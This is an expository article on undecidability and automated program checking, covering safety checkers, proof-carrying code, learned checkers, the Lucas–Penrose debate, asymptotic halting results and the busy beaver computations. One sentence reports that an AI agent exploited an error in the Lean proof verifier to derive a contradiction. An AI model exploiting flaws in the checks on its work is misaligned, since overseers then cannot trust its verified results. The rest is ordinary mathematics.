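For example, let O be the set of two-instruction programs in which the first instruction puts a number in a register and the second returns it. These programs delete no files. A checker can recognise them by their text, so it can approve all of them and reject every other program, even though safety is undecidable in general.

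No suitable A exists if O contains every safe program, because A would then have to equal P. Making infinitely many safe programs optional does not always help. Suppose every program has a label, "mandatory" or "optional", and the checker must approve all safe programs labeled "mandatory". We could then find out whether any program is safe by labeling it "mandatory" and submitting it, so this checker cannot exist either.

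A simple choice of A can exclude many good programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on all models with three, four and five states, which are small enough to classify exactly. One checker approved only models that contained no forbidden action, even in states they never reached. It accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Another checker, for confidentiality, approved only models that never publish anything. It accepted 35.3% of the confidential models with three states and 10.9% of those with five. Undecidability plays no part in finite models, so these losses occur because the checks are crude.

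A checker can accept many more programs if each one arrives with a proof that it is good. This approach is called proof-carrying code. The author of the program has to find the proof, and the checker only has to verify it, which takes a finite time. According to Kang and Kim, such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property of the program's state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Consider this program:

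```python
x = 0
while True:
    x = x + 2
    if x == 7:
        delete_file()
```

The invariant is that x is even. It holds at the start because 0 is even, and adding 2 preserves it. It rules out the deletion because 7 is odd. These facts prove that the program never deletes the file, although the program runs forever and no test could cover the whole run.

In a fixed proof system, the programs that can be proved safe form a semi-decidable set. The set of all safe programs is not semi-decidable, so a sound checker that relies on these proofs still misses infinitely many safe programs. An author who has not found a proof may not know whether to keep looking.

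Kang and Kim list four conditions that a real system's safety still depends on after someone has proved it safe. The program that verifies proofs must accept only valid ones, the axioms must be consistent, the formal rule must express what people meant by safety, and the model in the proof must match the machine that runs the program. In 2026, version 4.34.0 of the proof verifier Lean fixed three errors that AI testing had found. An AI agent had used one of them to derive a contradiction.

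The axioms need only be consistent here, even though a consistent system can prove some false statements. If a program broke the rule, it would do so in a finite run, and the axioms could prove this by calculation. If they also proved that the program was safe, they would be inconsistent.

### Tests on random programs

The theorems show that some programs defeat every checker, but not how common they are. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple register machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each by running it for a limited number of steps. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. The table shows how many of the unsafe 24-instruction programs passed the test.

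| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

At 64 steps, the test missed only two programs across all lengths, and from 128 steps it missed none. Most unsafe programs performed the forbidden action early, and the median was between step 2 and step 6 at every length. Shorter programs were easier to test. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions with two registers and the constants 0 and 1, and every unsafe one performed the forbidden action by step 6.

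For confidentiality, longer tests stopped missing leaks but still rejected some compliant programs. From 64 steps onwards, the share of compliant programs rejected stayed between 0.03% for the shortest programs and 0.37% for the longest. The test rejected 5,433 compliant programs at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096 steps. All of them published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so the two outputs had different lengths whenever the test stopped. A test that compared only the values both runs had published would accept these programs, but it would also accept every program that leaks its secret by ceasing to publish values.

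These rates apply only to programs made of randomly chosen instructions. A programmer can easily delay a violation by making the program count down from a large number first. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program that counts down from d first takes the forbidden action at step 2d + 3, so for any test, some program takes the action only after the test ends. Checkers did much worse on programs built from the checker's own text than on random ones. Every checker that did not run these programs for the full time limit was wrong each time.

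The Goldbach program passed tests of up to a million steps. A similar program, which searched for a square of at least one million, failed at step 1,001. The Goldbach program's test results are no evidence that it is safe beyond the numbers it checked.

The error rates also leave out programs that Pérez-Acle could not classify. Pérez-Acle labeled a program only if its run halted or provably repeated, or if its text showed whether it would halt. The unclassified programs are probably harder than average, so the true error rates may be higher. The simulations do not estimate how often programs written by people or by AI systems would defeat a checker.

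### Learned models and random choices

A language model can propose proofs, or inputs that might make a program misbehave, while an ordinary program checks each proposal. Kang and Kim ask whether a good enough model could overcome undecidability this way. Let R(a, w) be a check that always stops, where a is a problem and w is a proposed answer. For example, a can be a program, and w can be an input and a step limit. R can then test whether the program deletes a file on that input within that limit.

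Suppose the model generates a limited number of answers for each problem. The procedure outputs "yes" if any of them passes the check and "no" if all of them fail. Every "yes" is right, because an answer has passed the check. But if no procedure can decide which problems have an answer, then "no" is wrong for infinitely many problems. If it were wrong for only finitely many, we could add a list of those problems to the procedure, which would then always be right.

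The proof assumes only that the model is a computable function that always returns a proposal, so it applies both to a program that tries all possible answers in order and to a model trained on every known proof. If we remove the limit and ensure that every possible answer is eventually proposed, the procedure finds an answer whenever there is one but runs forever when there is none.

A better model can still solve far more problems in the time available, and Kang and Kim's result sets no limit on how many. Trying all possible proofs in order would take far too long to reach even a fairly short one, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. The result means only that the model's failure to find an answer does not prove that there is none.

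A model can also give a verdict directly, without proposing anything to check. Because a trained model is a program, it is then a checker, and the earlier theorems apply to it. If the model is sound, we can construct a good program q that it misses. For a large model, q would be extremely long because it would contain all of the model's parameters, but the model may also miss shorter programs.

Random choices do not help either. Suppose a checker tosses coins and gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every program. For s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a deterministic procedure can run the checker for s steps with every sequence of s tosses and count the verdicts. The right verdict eventually comes up in more than half of the sequences, while the wrong one never comes up in more than a third. The procedure could therefore decide the property by waiting for one verdict to pass half,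 so no such checker exists for an undecidable property.

If a checker uses random coin tosses but never approves a bad program, a deterministic procedure can try every sequence of tosses and confirm any program that the checker has some chance of approving. Pérez-Acle gives both arguments and notes that they do not apply to a checker that only has to be accurate on average over some collection of programs.

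### Accurate systems that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level. They call a system accurate if it may abstain but is right whenever it answers, trusted if some people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it has some chance of solving every case for which a person has a provably correct solution.

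In the simplest case, the system A is deterministic and always stops, and its task is to identify programs that stop on every input. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "always stops", and otherwise stops. If A is accurate, it cannot output "always stops" for G, so G always stops. People who assume that A is accurate can follow this argument to the correct answer, but A cannot output that answer, so it is not human-level.

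A different version of G works even if A makes random choices or sometimes runs forever. It takes as input a program P and a text T. If T is a valid step-by-step record of A concluding that P always stops, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns an output different from P's. Otherwise G stops at once. If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always stops. If T recorded a possible run in which A approved G, then G on the input (G, T) would have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible. So A approves G with probability zero.

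Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that only have to be calibrated. If such a system outputs "halts" with a probability p above zero, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. They construct a program that runs the system repeatedly on the program's own text to estimate whether the system outputs "halts" more than half the time. The program loops forever if so and stops otherwise. Any positive probability of outputting "halts" would then differ from the program's actual probability of halting by more than 0.25. A calibrated system that always stops therefore never outputs "halts" for this program, even though the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

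The result also has a version with a time limit. For any T, there is a program for which people who trust the checker A can give a constant-length proof that it does not halt within T steps. If A is accurate but runs for fewer than about T steps, it has to abstain on that program.

The people in these arguments can solve the problem only because they assume that A is accurate. If that assumption is wrong, G may run forever, and their proof would then reach a false conclusion. A cannot use the assumption to approve G, because G would then loop forever and A would be inaccurate. Another program could use the assumption and approve G correctly. The theorem therefore establishes a difference between A and any other person or program that assumes A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan note that an improved system that solves G has a counterexample of its own, and they do not claim that people can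 reason better than all AI systems.

### Turing's reply to the mathematical objection

Some philosophers have drawn a stronger conclusion, that undecidability shows that people are more than machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called an early form of this argument "the mathematical objection". For any machine that answers questions, we can describe a related machine and ask the first whether the second will ever answer "Yes" to anything. If we choose the second machine suitably, the first gives a wrong answer or none. The objection is that people do not have this limitation.

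Turing replied that nobody had proved that people are free of the limits that apply to machines. He admitted that catching a machine in an error makes us feel superior, but thought this unimportant because we often give wrong answers ourselves. It also shows our superiority over only that machine, and another machine may be able to answer a question that the first could not. A person might be cleverer than any given machine, he wrote, "but then again there might be other machines cleverer again".

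The philosopher J. R. Lucas nevertheless defended the objection, writing in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) that Gödel's theorem "seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false". Mechanism is the view that we can explain minds as machines. In a retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 2003), he described the 1961 paper as written in the wake of Turing's. Turing's theorem would have been easier to prove and applies more directly to machines, but Lucas thought Gödel's offered something more.

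Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. For any consistent system S that includes enough arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in S". If S proved it, the sentence would be false, so S cannot prove it, and the sentence is true. Lucas argued that a machine that produces theorems corresponds to such a system and can never produce its own Gödel sentence, while a person can see that the sentence is true. Adding the sentence to the machine gives a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books in 1989 and 1994, and concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes.

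Most scholars reject the argument. One objection is that the Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and a person may not know that it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reports that Hilary Putnam raised this point with Lucas before the 1961 paper appeared. If a person's reasoning corresponds to a consistent formal system, then by Gödel's second theorem that system cannot prove its own consistency. If human reasoning is inconsistent, the argument does not apply to it. Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything.

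C. H. Whiteley replied in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can see that this sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. So a person can have the same kind of limitation that Lucas attributed to machines.

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf pointed out that we must understand a system well to construct its Gödel sentence. Similarly, we can write the program q only if we have the text of the checker. People might be machines whose program is too complicated for them ever to understand, in which case they could not construct their own Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help.

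## What share of all programs a procedure can decide

Undecidability guarantees that any procedure for the halting problem fails on infinitely many programs, but a procedure that failed on only a tiny share of them could still be useful. Whether one exists depends on how we count programs. The share of failures can shrink towards zero as programs get larger in some machine models and languages, but not in others.

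A procedure's failure share at size n is the proportion of programs of that size for which it gives a wrong answer, abstains or runs forever. Only the failure share at large sizes matters here, because a procedure can store the right answers for all programs up to any given size.

A procedure can tell that some Turing machines never stop without running them. A two-symbol machine with n states, plus a separate halting state, has 2n entries in its table. Each entry is one of 4(n + 1) possible actions, because it specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move, and one of n + 1 states to enter next. If no entry leads to the halting state, the machine never stops. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, calculate that the proportion of n-state machines with no such entry is (n/(n + 1))²ⁿ, which tends to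 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows. The procedure can output "does not stop" for these machines and abstain on all others.

### Machines that run off the tape

For machines whose tape has a left end, Hamkins and Miasnikov raised the share from 13.5% to a value that approaches 100% as the number of states grows. The machine starts on the leftmost square of a blank tape. If it tries to move left from there, it falls off, and the run ends without counting as a halt. Their procedure runs an n-state machine for at most n steps. It answers if the machine halts or falls off before repeating a state, and otherwise gives no answer.

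The proof that this covers almost all machines has three steps:

1. Choose a number of steps k. If n is much larger than k, almost every machine enters a new state at each of its first k steps, because it has used only a few of the n states so far.
2. When a machine enters a new state, nothing in the run so far depends on the table entries for that state. Of all the tables that agree up to this point, half move left next and half move right. The head therefore moves like a random walk.
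3. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk of this kind reaches every position eventually, with probability 1. So we can choose k large enough that the walk almost certainly falls off the left end within k steps, and then choose n large enough for step 1.

Half of all machines fall off the tape at the first step, and a random walk has about a 92% chance of falling off within 100 steps. A machine with a million states has only about a 0.5% chance of repeating a state in that time, so over 91% of these machines fall off within 100 steps. After that, running the walk four times as long only halves the probability that it is still on the tape.

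Since almost every machine falls off the tape, a program that always outputs "does not stop" is also right for a share of machines that tends to 100%. If we counted falling off as halting, the same would be true of a program that always outputs "stops". The only advantage of Hamkins and Miasnikov's procedure over these programs is that it never gives a wrong answer.

Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls this "an anomaly stealing the result", meaning that the proof works for a reason that has little to do with what makes halting hard. Hamkins and Miasnikov also call the dependence on the model unsatisfactory. Their argument fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, or if a machine can continue after trying to move left from the left end. It works on an infinite plane of squares if one square is broken and ends the run when the head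 reaches it, because random walks in two dimensions also reach every position.

*Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) left the case of two-way tapes open, and it was still open in 2015, according to *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen).

### A limit on how fast failures can disappear

In 2007 Alexander Rybalov proved that if a procedure never answers wrongly, the share of machines it fails to decide cannot fall exponentially fast as the number of states grows, whatever kind of tape the machines use. The proof uses copies of machines with extra states that the copies never enter.

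A machine M with m states can be turned into an n-state machine by adding n − m unreachable states. The table entries for the new states can be anything, so these copies of M make up 1/(4(n + 1))²ᵐ of all n-state machines. For m = 2 and n = 100, that is about 1 in 27 billion. An exponentially small share such as 1/2ⁿ is far smaller, about 1 in 10³⁰ for n = 100, and the ratio between the two grows with n. If the procedure's share of failures shrank exponentially, failures would eventually be rarer than copies of M, so the procedure would have to answer correctly for at least one copy. We could then run it on larger and larger copies of M in parallel until it answered. This would decide halting for every machine, which is impossible.

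In *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) extended this to a version of Rice's theorem. They also found natural problems that remain undecidable on every set of inputs whose share tends to 100%, however slowly.

### How the choice of language changes the share

One can easily design a language in which almost every program is trivial. Valmari's example is SpaciousC++, in which a program runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its text consists of spaces, and otherwise halts at once. Any C++ program can be rewritten in this language by adding spaces. But almost no long text starts with that many spaces, so a procedure that checks only for the spaces answers correctly for almost all long texts. Nancy Lynch showed in 1974 that spreading programs out and filling the gaps can make the share of programs on which a procedure fails tend to 0, tend to 1, or oscillate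 between the two.

Syntax errors can have the same effect. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler (2005), in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, studied BF, a minimal language with eight one-character instructions. Its only syntax rule is that brackets must match. Of the 64 texts with two characters, 37 are valid programs, but the valid share tends to zero as texts get longer. If we count invalid texts as programs that never halt, a syntax check decides almost every case.

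To exclude such tricks, Köhler and colleagues consider what they call dense encodings, in which the programs that compute any given function make up at least some positive share, which can depend on the function, of all programs at every large size. The valid BF programs, listed in order of length, form a dense encoding. BF skips a loop if the current memory cell contains 0, as every cell does at the start. We can therefore put a loop containing any valid program in front of a program p without changing what p does. If p has m characters, the resulting programs make up at least 1/8ᵐ⁺² of the valid programs of each sufficiently large length.

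In a dense encoding, the diagonal argument yields errors on a positive share of programs, not just one. Let T be a procedure that always answers whether a program stops on its own text, and let g be the program that the diagonal proof builds from T. If g′ computes the same function as g, then g′ run on its own text does what g would do with that text, which is the opposite of T's answer for g′. So T is wrong about every such g′, and because the encoding is dense, these make up a positive share of all programs.

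Fixing the input does not make the halting problem easier to decide, but it can change the share of programs on which a procedure fails. Köhler and colleagues give an encoding in which program number n is written as n 1s, then a 0, then any symbols, which the machine ignores. Half of all texts begin with 0 and stand for program 0, a quarter stand for program 1, and so on. If every program starts with an empty input, a procedure that stores the answers for the first ten programs is right for 99.9% of long texts. This does not work if each program runs on its own text, because the ignored symbols are then part of its input, and copies of one program can behave differently.

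### The exact bounds

Lynch, and later Bienvenu and colleagues, obtained stronger results for languages that express programs compactly. A language is optimal if its shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest in any other language. It is effectively optimal if a translator can turn every program from another language into an equivalent one that is at most a constant number of bits longer.

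In the table, ε and c are positive numbers that depend on the language but not on the procedure, and δ is any positive number, however small.

| Programs counted | How the procedure may fail | Bounds on the failure share |
|---|---|---|
| Program–input pairs in a dense encoding (Köhler and colleagues) | wrong answers | every procedure: at least ε at infinitely many sizes; some procedure: at most δ at infinitely many sizes |
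| Programs without input in an optimal language (Bienvenu and colleagues) | any way | the same two bounds; also, for every procedure, a positive lower bound of its own at all large sizes |
| Programs without input in an effectively optimal language (Bienvenu and colleagues) | abstaining or running forever | every procedure: at least c at all large sizes |

Köhler and colleagues also assume that the program and the input are combined into one text in a way that does not favour a few programs. Lynch had already proved a bound like the last one for programs that run on their own text.

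Bienvenu and colleagues use a counting argument to prove that the lower bound holds at all large sizes. Let Cₙ be the number of programs of at most n bits that stop.

1. Anyone who knows n and Cₙ can find out which of these programs stop, by running them all until Cₙ have stopped. They can then write down a text that none of the programs outputs. Since no program of n bits or fewer produces this text, no description of Cₙ can be much shorter than n bits.
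2. Suppose that a procedure A fails on a share of only 1/2ᵈ of the programs. If we run A on all of them until no more than that share lack an answer, the number of "stops" answers is close to Cₙ. We can write the difference in about n − d bits.
3. This difference, together with d and the text of A, describes Cₙ. The number d takes far fewer than d bits to write, so if d were large enough, the description would be too short. The failure share therefore cannot fall below a certain positive limit.

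The limit depends on the length of A. But for infinitely many n, the binary digits of n begin with the text of A, so we do not need to describe A separately. A single ε therefore works for every procedure at infinitely many sizes. Bienvenu and colleagues show that both lower bounds also apply to procedures that toss coins.

Valmari proved that for C++ programs without comments, paired with input files, every procedure fails on a share of at least 1/(2 × 256ᴸ⁺¹) at infinitely many sizes. Here L is the length in bytes of a particular program that has to run other C++ programs. Even if L were only 1,000, the bound would be about 1 in 10^2411. The theorem rules out a failure share that tends to zero, but it doesn't rule out a procedure that nobody would ever see fail on a random program.

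### Why error rates oscillate

The first two rows of the table imply that the failure share of some procedures keeps falling below δ and rising above ε.

Suppose δ is 1%, and round the share of programs that stop at each size down to a whole percentage. At least one percentage must come up at infinitely many sizes. Let r be the smallest that does. From some size onwards, the true share is never below r. The procedure runs all programs of a given size in parallel until r percent have stopped, then outputs "stops" for those and "does not stop" for the rest. Its only errors are programs that stop later, so its failure share is about the true share minus r. This is below 1% at sizes where the rounded share equals r, but 1% or more at sizes where the rounded share is higher.

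So the procedure's error rate rises and falls with the share of programs that stop. That share has no limit as program size grows. If it had one, we could choose a fixed guess just below it, and the same method would make the failure share as small as we liked at all large sizes, which contradicts the bound ε. No procedure can predict the share accurately enough at every large size either, because that would lead to the same contradiction.

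### Programs that have already run for a long time

People often assume that a program that has run for a very long time will never stop. Calude and Stay (2008), in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, tried to justify this assumption using probability. They choose a time at random from a computable probability distribution over 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any k, they can calculate a time T such that, if a program is still running at T, the probability that it stops at a randomly chosen later time is less than 1/2ᵏ.

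Valmari points out that this holds simply because the times after T have a total probability below 1/2ᵏ. The bound therefore comes from the choice of distribution and would be the same for a program that was certain to stop at step T + 1.

Calude and Stay's other main result does concern the programs. A program of N bits that stops can be extended slightly to print the number of steps it takes, so that number has a description of about N bits. Most numbers above roughly 2²ᴺ have no description that short. If the program has not stopped by step 2²ᴺ⁺²ᶜ⁺¹, where c is a small constant, it can stop only at a time that has such a short description, and the share of all times that have one tends to zero.

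But stopping times can be rare even if many programs stop late. There are only 2ᴺ programs of N bits and each stops at most once, so their stopping times would be rare among all times even if every program stopped late.

The bounds of Bienvenu and colleagues also restrict what the paper's title can mean. A procedure can run every program up to some computable time limit and output "does not stop" for those still running. It is wrong only about programs that stop after the limit. In an optimal language, these make up more than some positive share of all programs at every large size, whatever the limit.

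Bienvenu and colleagues also worked out how long we would have to wait for all but a share of 1/2ᵏ of the programs that ever stop to finish. Apart from small corrections to k, the wait is B(k), the longest time that any program of at most k bits runs before stopping. Since B grows faster than any computable function, no procedure can calculate a long enough wait for every k.

Calude and Stay's threshold can be calculated, but it is far too large to use. On one universal machine, the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture takes 3,484 bits, which puts the threshold above 10^2097 steps. The threshold also depends on the machine. Calude and Stay note that someone could build a universal machine that runs such a search when given a one-bit program. The threshold would then be tiny, but we would know no more about the conjecture. *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*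 (Calude and Desfontaines, 2015) shows that the threshold cannot be significantly improved.

### Programs that people write or an adversary chooses

Hamkins and Miasnikov's procedure gives no answer when a machine enters a state twice, which happens whenever the machine completes a pass through a loop. For example, the two-state machine described earlier, which checks whether a row of 1s has even length, returns to its starting state after two steps on the input 11, so the procedure gives no answer. The procedure fails to answer for only a vanishing share of programs, but that share includes nearly every program that someone would want to check.

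People do not write programs by filling in tables at random, so a high success rate on random programs is no evidence of a high success rate on theirs. The same applies to Pérez-Acle's simulations. The negative results do not carry over to people's programs either. Programmers usually intend their programs to stop and often write loops that can easily be proved to stop, so a tool may do much better on their code than on the hard cases constructed in the theorems. To find out, we have to test the tool on code that people have written.

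The share of programs a procedure can decide hardly matters against an adversary who has the procedure's text, because the adversary needs only one program on which the procedure fails, and the diagonal argument provides one. If the procedure stores the right answer for that program, the adversary can add unreachable instructions to the program and submit the altered copy.

Deciding a high share of programs is useful when the programs come from the distribution in the theorem, or when someone has to check every machine of a given size. A quick test that never gives a wrong answer can then remove the trivial machines, including those with no transition to the halting state, and leave the others for slower methods.

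## Small Turing machines examined one by one

The busy beaver project tries to determine, for every Turing machine of a given size, whether it halts when started on a blank tape. It is the most thorough test of what people can learn about halting when the input is fixed and the set of programs is finite. The project has settled every two-symbol machine with up to five states. About 1,300 six-state machines remain undecided, and whether at least one of them halts depends on a question that resembles the Collatz conjecture.

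### The busy beaver numbers

The busy beaver number BB(n) is the most steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine that stops can take from a blank tape. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 as a simple example of a function that no program computes. The step at which the machine stops counts too. BB(2) is 6, and this machine reaches it:

| State | Scans a blank | Scans a 1 |
|---|---|---|
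| A | writes 1, moves right, enters B | moves left, enters B |
| B | writes 1, moves left, enters A | stops |

From a blank tape, the machine moves right, left, left, left and right. At the sixth step it scans a 1 in state B and stops, leaving four 1s on the tape. No two-state machine that stops takes longer, so any two-state machine still running after six steps will run forever.

In the same way, anyone who knew BB(n) could decide blank-tape halting for all n-state machines by running each of them for BB(n) steps. A procedure that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore decide blank-tape halting for all machines. No such procedure exists, because blank-tape halting is as hard as H.

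An upper bound on BB(n) would work as well as the exact value for deciding H, so no computable function stays above BB(n) for every n. Conversely, a device that decides H would be enough to compute BB(n). We could use it to find which n-state machines halt, run those, and record the longest run.

For any fixed number of states, halting on a blank tape is decidable, because a finite table holds all the answers. Examining the machines one by one is an attempt to find that table and prove it correct.

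### Settling the fifth number

The first five busy beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, which proved that BB(5) is at least this large. Proving that it is no larger required showing that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or runs forever. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever do so.

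An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. Most of its members were amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025). A contributor known only as mxdys assembled the final proof in Coq, the proof checker now called Rocq. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works.

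A five-state machine has ten entries in its table. Each entry is either empty, which makes the machine stop, or one of 20 possible actions, so there are 21¹⁰ tables, or about 16.7 trillion. The proof avoids checking most of them by filling in entries only when the machine reaches them. It starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches an empty entry, then makes one copy of the table for each way of filling that entry and continues with each copy. The proof also skips machines that differ from others only in the names of their states or in having left and right swapped. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

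Each machine then goes through a series of programs that the collaboration calls deciders. A decider outputs "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown", and whenever it outputs either of the first two, it is right. In the terms used earlier, it is a sound checker that may abstain.

The first decider detects machines that loop, either by returning to exactly the same configuration or by repeating it at a different place on the tape. The simplest example of the second kind is a machine that moves right forever over blank squares. Looping machines and machines that stop early together account for almost 97% of the total.

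Most of the other deciders look for an invariant. They try to find a set of configurations that includes the blank starting tape, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. Consider this three-state machine:

| State | Scans a blank | Scans a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | writes 1, moves left, enters B | moves right, stays in A |
| B | writes 1, moves right, enters C | moves left, stays in B |
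| C | stops | moves right, enters A |

The machine sweeps back and forth over a row of 1s and adds one at each end, so it never repeats a configuration, even in a shifted position. It would stop if it ever scanned a blank in state C. But the tape always contains a single unbroken row of 1s, and the machine enters C only after adding a 1 at the left end and stepping right, onto a square that already held a 1. So it never stops. The invariant here is the set of all configurations with one row of 1s, of any length, in which the head is

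- in state A, on the row or on the blank just to its right,
- in state B, on the row or on the blank just to its left, or
- in state C, on the row.

The row is empty only at the start, in state A.

The deciders differ in the kinds of set they can describe. The table shows how many machines each method settled.

| Method | What it catches | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | early stops and repeated configurations, shifted or not | 175,373,810 |
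| n-gram Closed Position Set | invariants that list which stretches of n symbols can occur on each side of the head | 6,005,142 |
| Repeated Word List | invariants made of repeated blocks, with all large numbers of repetitions treated alike | 6,577 |
| Finite Automata Reduction | invariants that a program with fixed memory can recognise by reading the tape once | 23 |
| Weighted Finite Automata Reduction | invariants that also require keeping a running total | 17 |
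| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | machines that stop late | 183 |
| Comparison | machines that soon behave like one already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | everything else | 13 |

For the 40 machines in the two automata rows, the Coq proof contains the invariant, which people had found beforehand, and only checks it, as in proof-carrying code.

The last 13 machines run forever, but no decider could show it. One of them, Skelet #1, takes more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it starts to repeat itself. It is named after Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, whose program left 43 five-state machines undecided in 2003. Another, Skelet #17, never settles into a simple pattern. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) represents the machine's tape as a list of whole numbers, gives rules for updating the list, and uses them to prove that the machine never stops. The Coq version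 of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

Coq checks that the deciders are correct. It also generates the 181 million machines and runs the deciders on them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a file of 121 lines that states the theorem and its definitions. Brady's 1983 proof for BB(4) required more trust, because Brady inspected the last machines on printouts and reported that it "was determined to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop. The Coq proof confirmed that BB(4) is 107.

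The result for five states covers only the blank tape. For some of these machines, nobody knows whether halting on other inputs is decidable.

### Where the sixth number stands

The longest known run of a six-state machine that stops is too long to write out in ordinary notation. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the bound that mxdys proved in June 2025:

BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8

Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one before. The next number is a tower of 10s whose height is 10↑↑8, and the last is a tower whose height is that number. Nobody can run such a machine step by step, so people prove rules that summarise huge numbers of steps at once and apply those instead.

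No upper limit is known for six-state machines, because some are still undecided. Building tables only as needed, as for five states, gives about 33 billion machines. On October 30, 2026, 1,303 of these were still undecided, or about one in 25 million. Many are equivalent, and merging them leaves 608. The merged list had 1,326 entries at the end of 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki, but part of the decrease since then comes from finding more equivalences.

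A failure rate of one in 25 million is excellent by the previous section's measure, but it is not enough to determine BB(6), because any undecided machine might stop after a longer run than the current record.

### Antihydra

Antihydra, one of these machines, shows why it may be hard to settle whether the rest of the machines on the list halt. Contributors singled it out in June 2024. At certain moments its tape contains two rows of 1s separated by a single blank, and only the lengths of the rows change from one such moment to the next.

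Let c be the length of the first row, and let x be the length of the second row plus 4. Antihydra first reaches this form after 11 steps, with c = 0 and x = 8. From then on it follows these rules:

- If x is even, it replaces x with 3x/2 and adds 2 to c.
- If x is odd and c is at least 1, it replaces x with (3x − 1)/2 and subtracts 1 from c.
- If x is odd and c is 0, it stops.

The table shows the first few rounds. The last column uses exact step counts from *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026).

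| x | Even or odd | c | Machine steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | even | 0 | 11 |
| 12 | even | 2 | 58 |
| 18 | even | 4 | 169 |
| 27 | odd | 6 | 419 |
| 40 | even | 5 | 919 |
| 60 | even | 7 | 2,128 |

From 27, for example, the machine goes to (81 − 1)/2 = 40, and c falls from 6 to 5. The terms after 60 are 90, 135, 202 and 303. Antihydra stops if and only if the sequence at some point contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

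This almost certainly never happens. Suppose that each x were even or odd with equal probability, like a coin toss. Then c would rise by 1/2 per round on average. Let r be the probability that c ever falls below its current value. Half the time it falls at once, and otherwise it rises by 2 and has to fall three times, so

r = 1/2 + r³/2

The relevant solution is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. For large c, the probability of ever stopping is about r^c. People have calculated the sequence far enough for c to pass a billion, and Blanchard and colleagues put the remaining probability of stopping at about 4.84 × 10^−224394395.

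But the sequence isn't random, because every term follows from the number 8, and no one knows how to prove that odd numbers never get so far ahead. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict that a machine will certainly stop even when someone has proved that it never does. They use Conway's word "probviously", a blend of "probabilistically" and "obviously", for conclusions based on probabilistic models. For another six-state machine, the estimated chance of stopping is 2/5, which is too close to even to suggest an answer.

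Conway's undecidability theorem for Collatz-like functions does not apply to Antihydra, because the theorem concerns a function applied to every starting number. Antihydra starts only from 8, so its halting problem is a single yes-or-no question and therefore decidable.

### AI systems and the undecided machines

Someone had to notice Antihydra's rows of 1s before anyone could ask about odd and even numbers. Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system that looks for such descriptions automatically. It works in four stages:

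1. An ordinary program runs the machine and compresses its tape into repeated blocks, such as "two 1s, a 0, eight 1s".
2. A version of the language model Gemini guesses rules for how the numbers of repetitions change, and tests them on further runs.
3. The model writes an informal proof of the rules, and revises it after separate checks.
4. An AI agent turns the proof into Lean, which verifies it.

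The system started from about 1,000 undecided six-state machines. It found and proved an exact set of Collatz-like rules for eleven that had no published analysis. It also proved rules for 15 machines that people had already studied, one of them with two states and five symbols.

Dos Santos and colleagues proved that each of the eleven machines stops exactly when its rules lead to a particular kind of configuration, but whether that ever happens is still open. They provisionally call the machines Cryptids, the community's name for machines like Antihydra. The community uses the name only when the arithmetic question looks hard, and some of these eleven may turn out to be easy.

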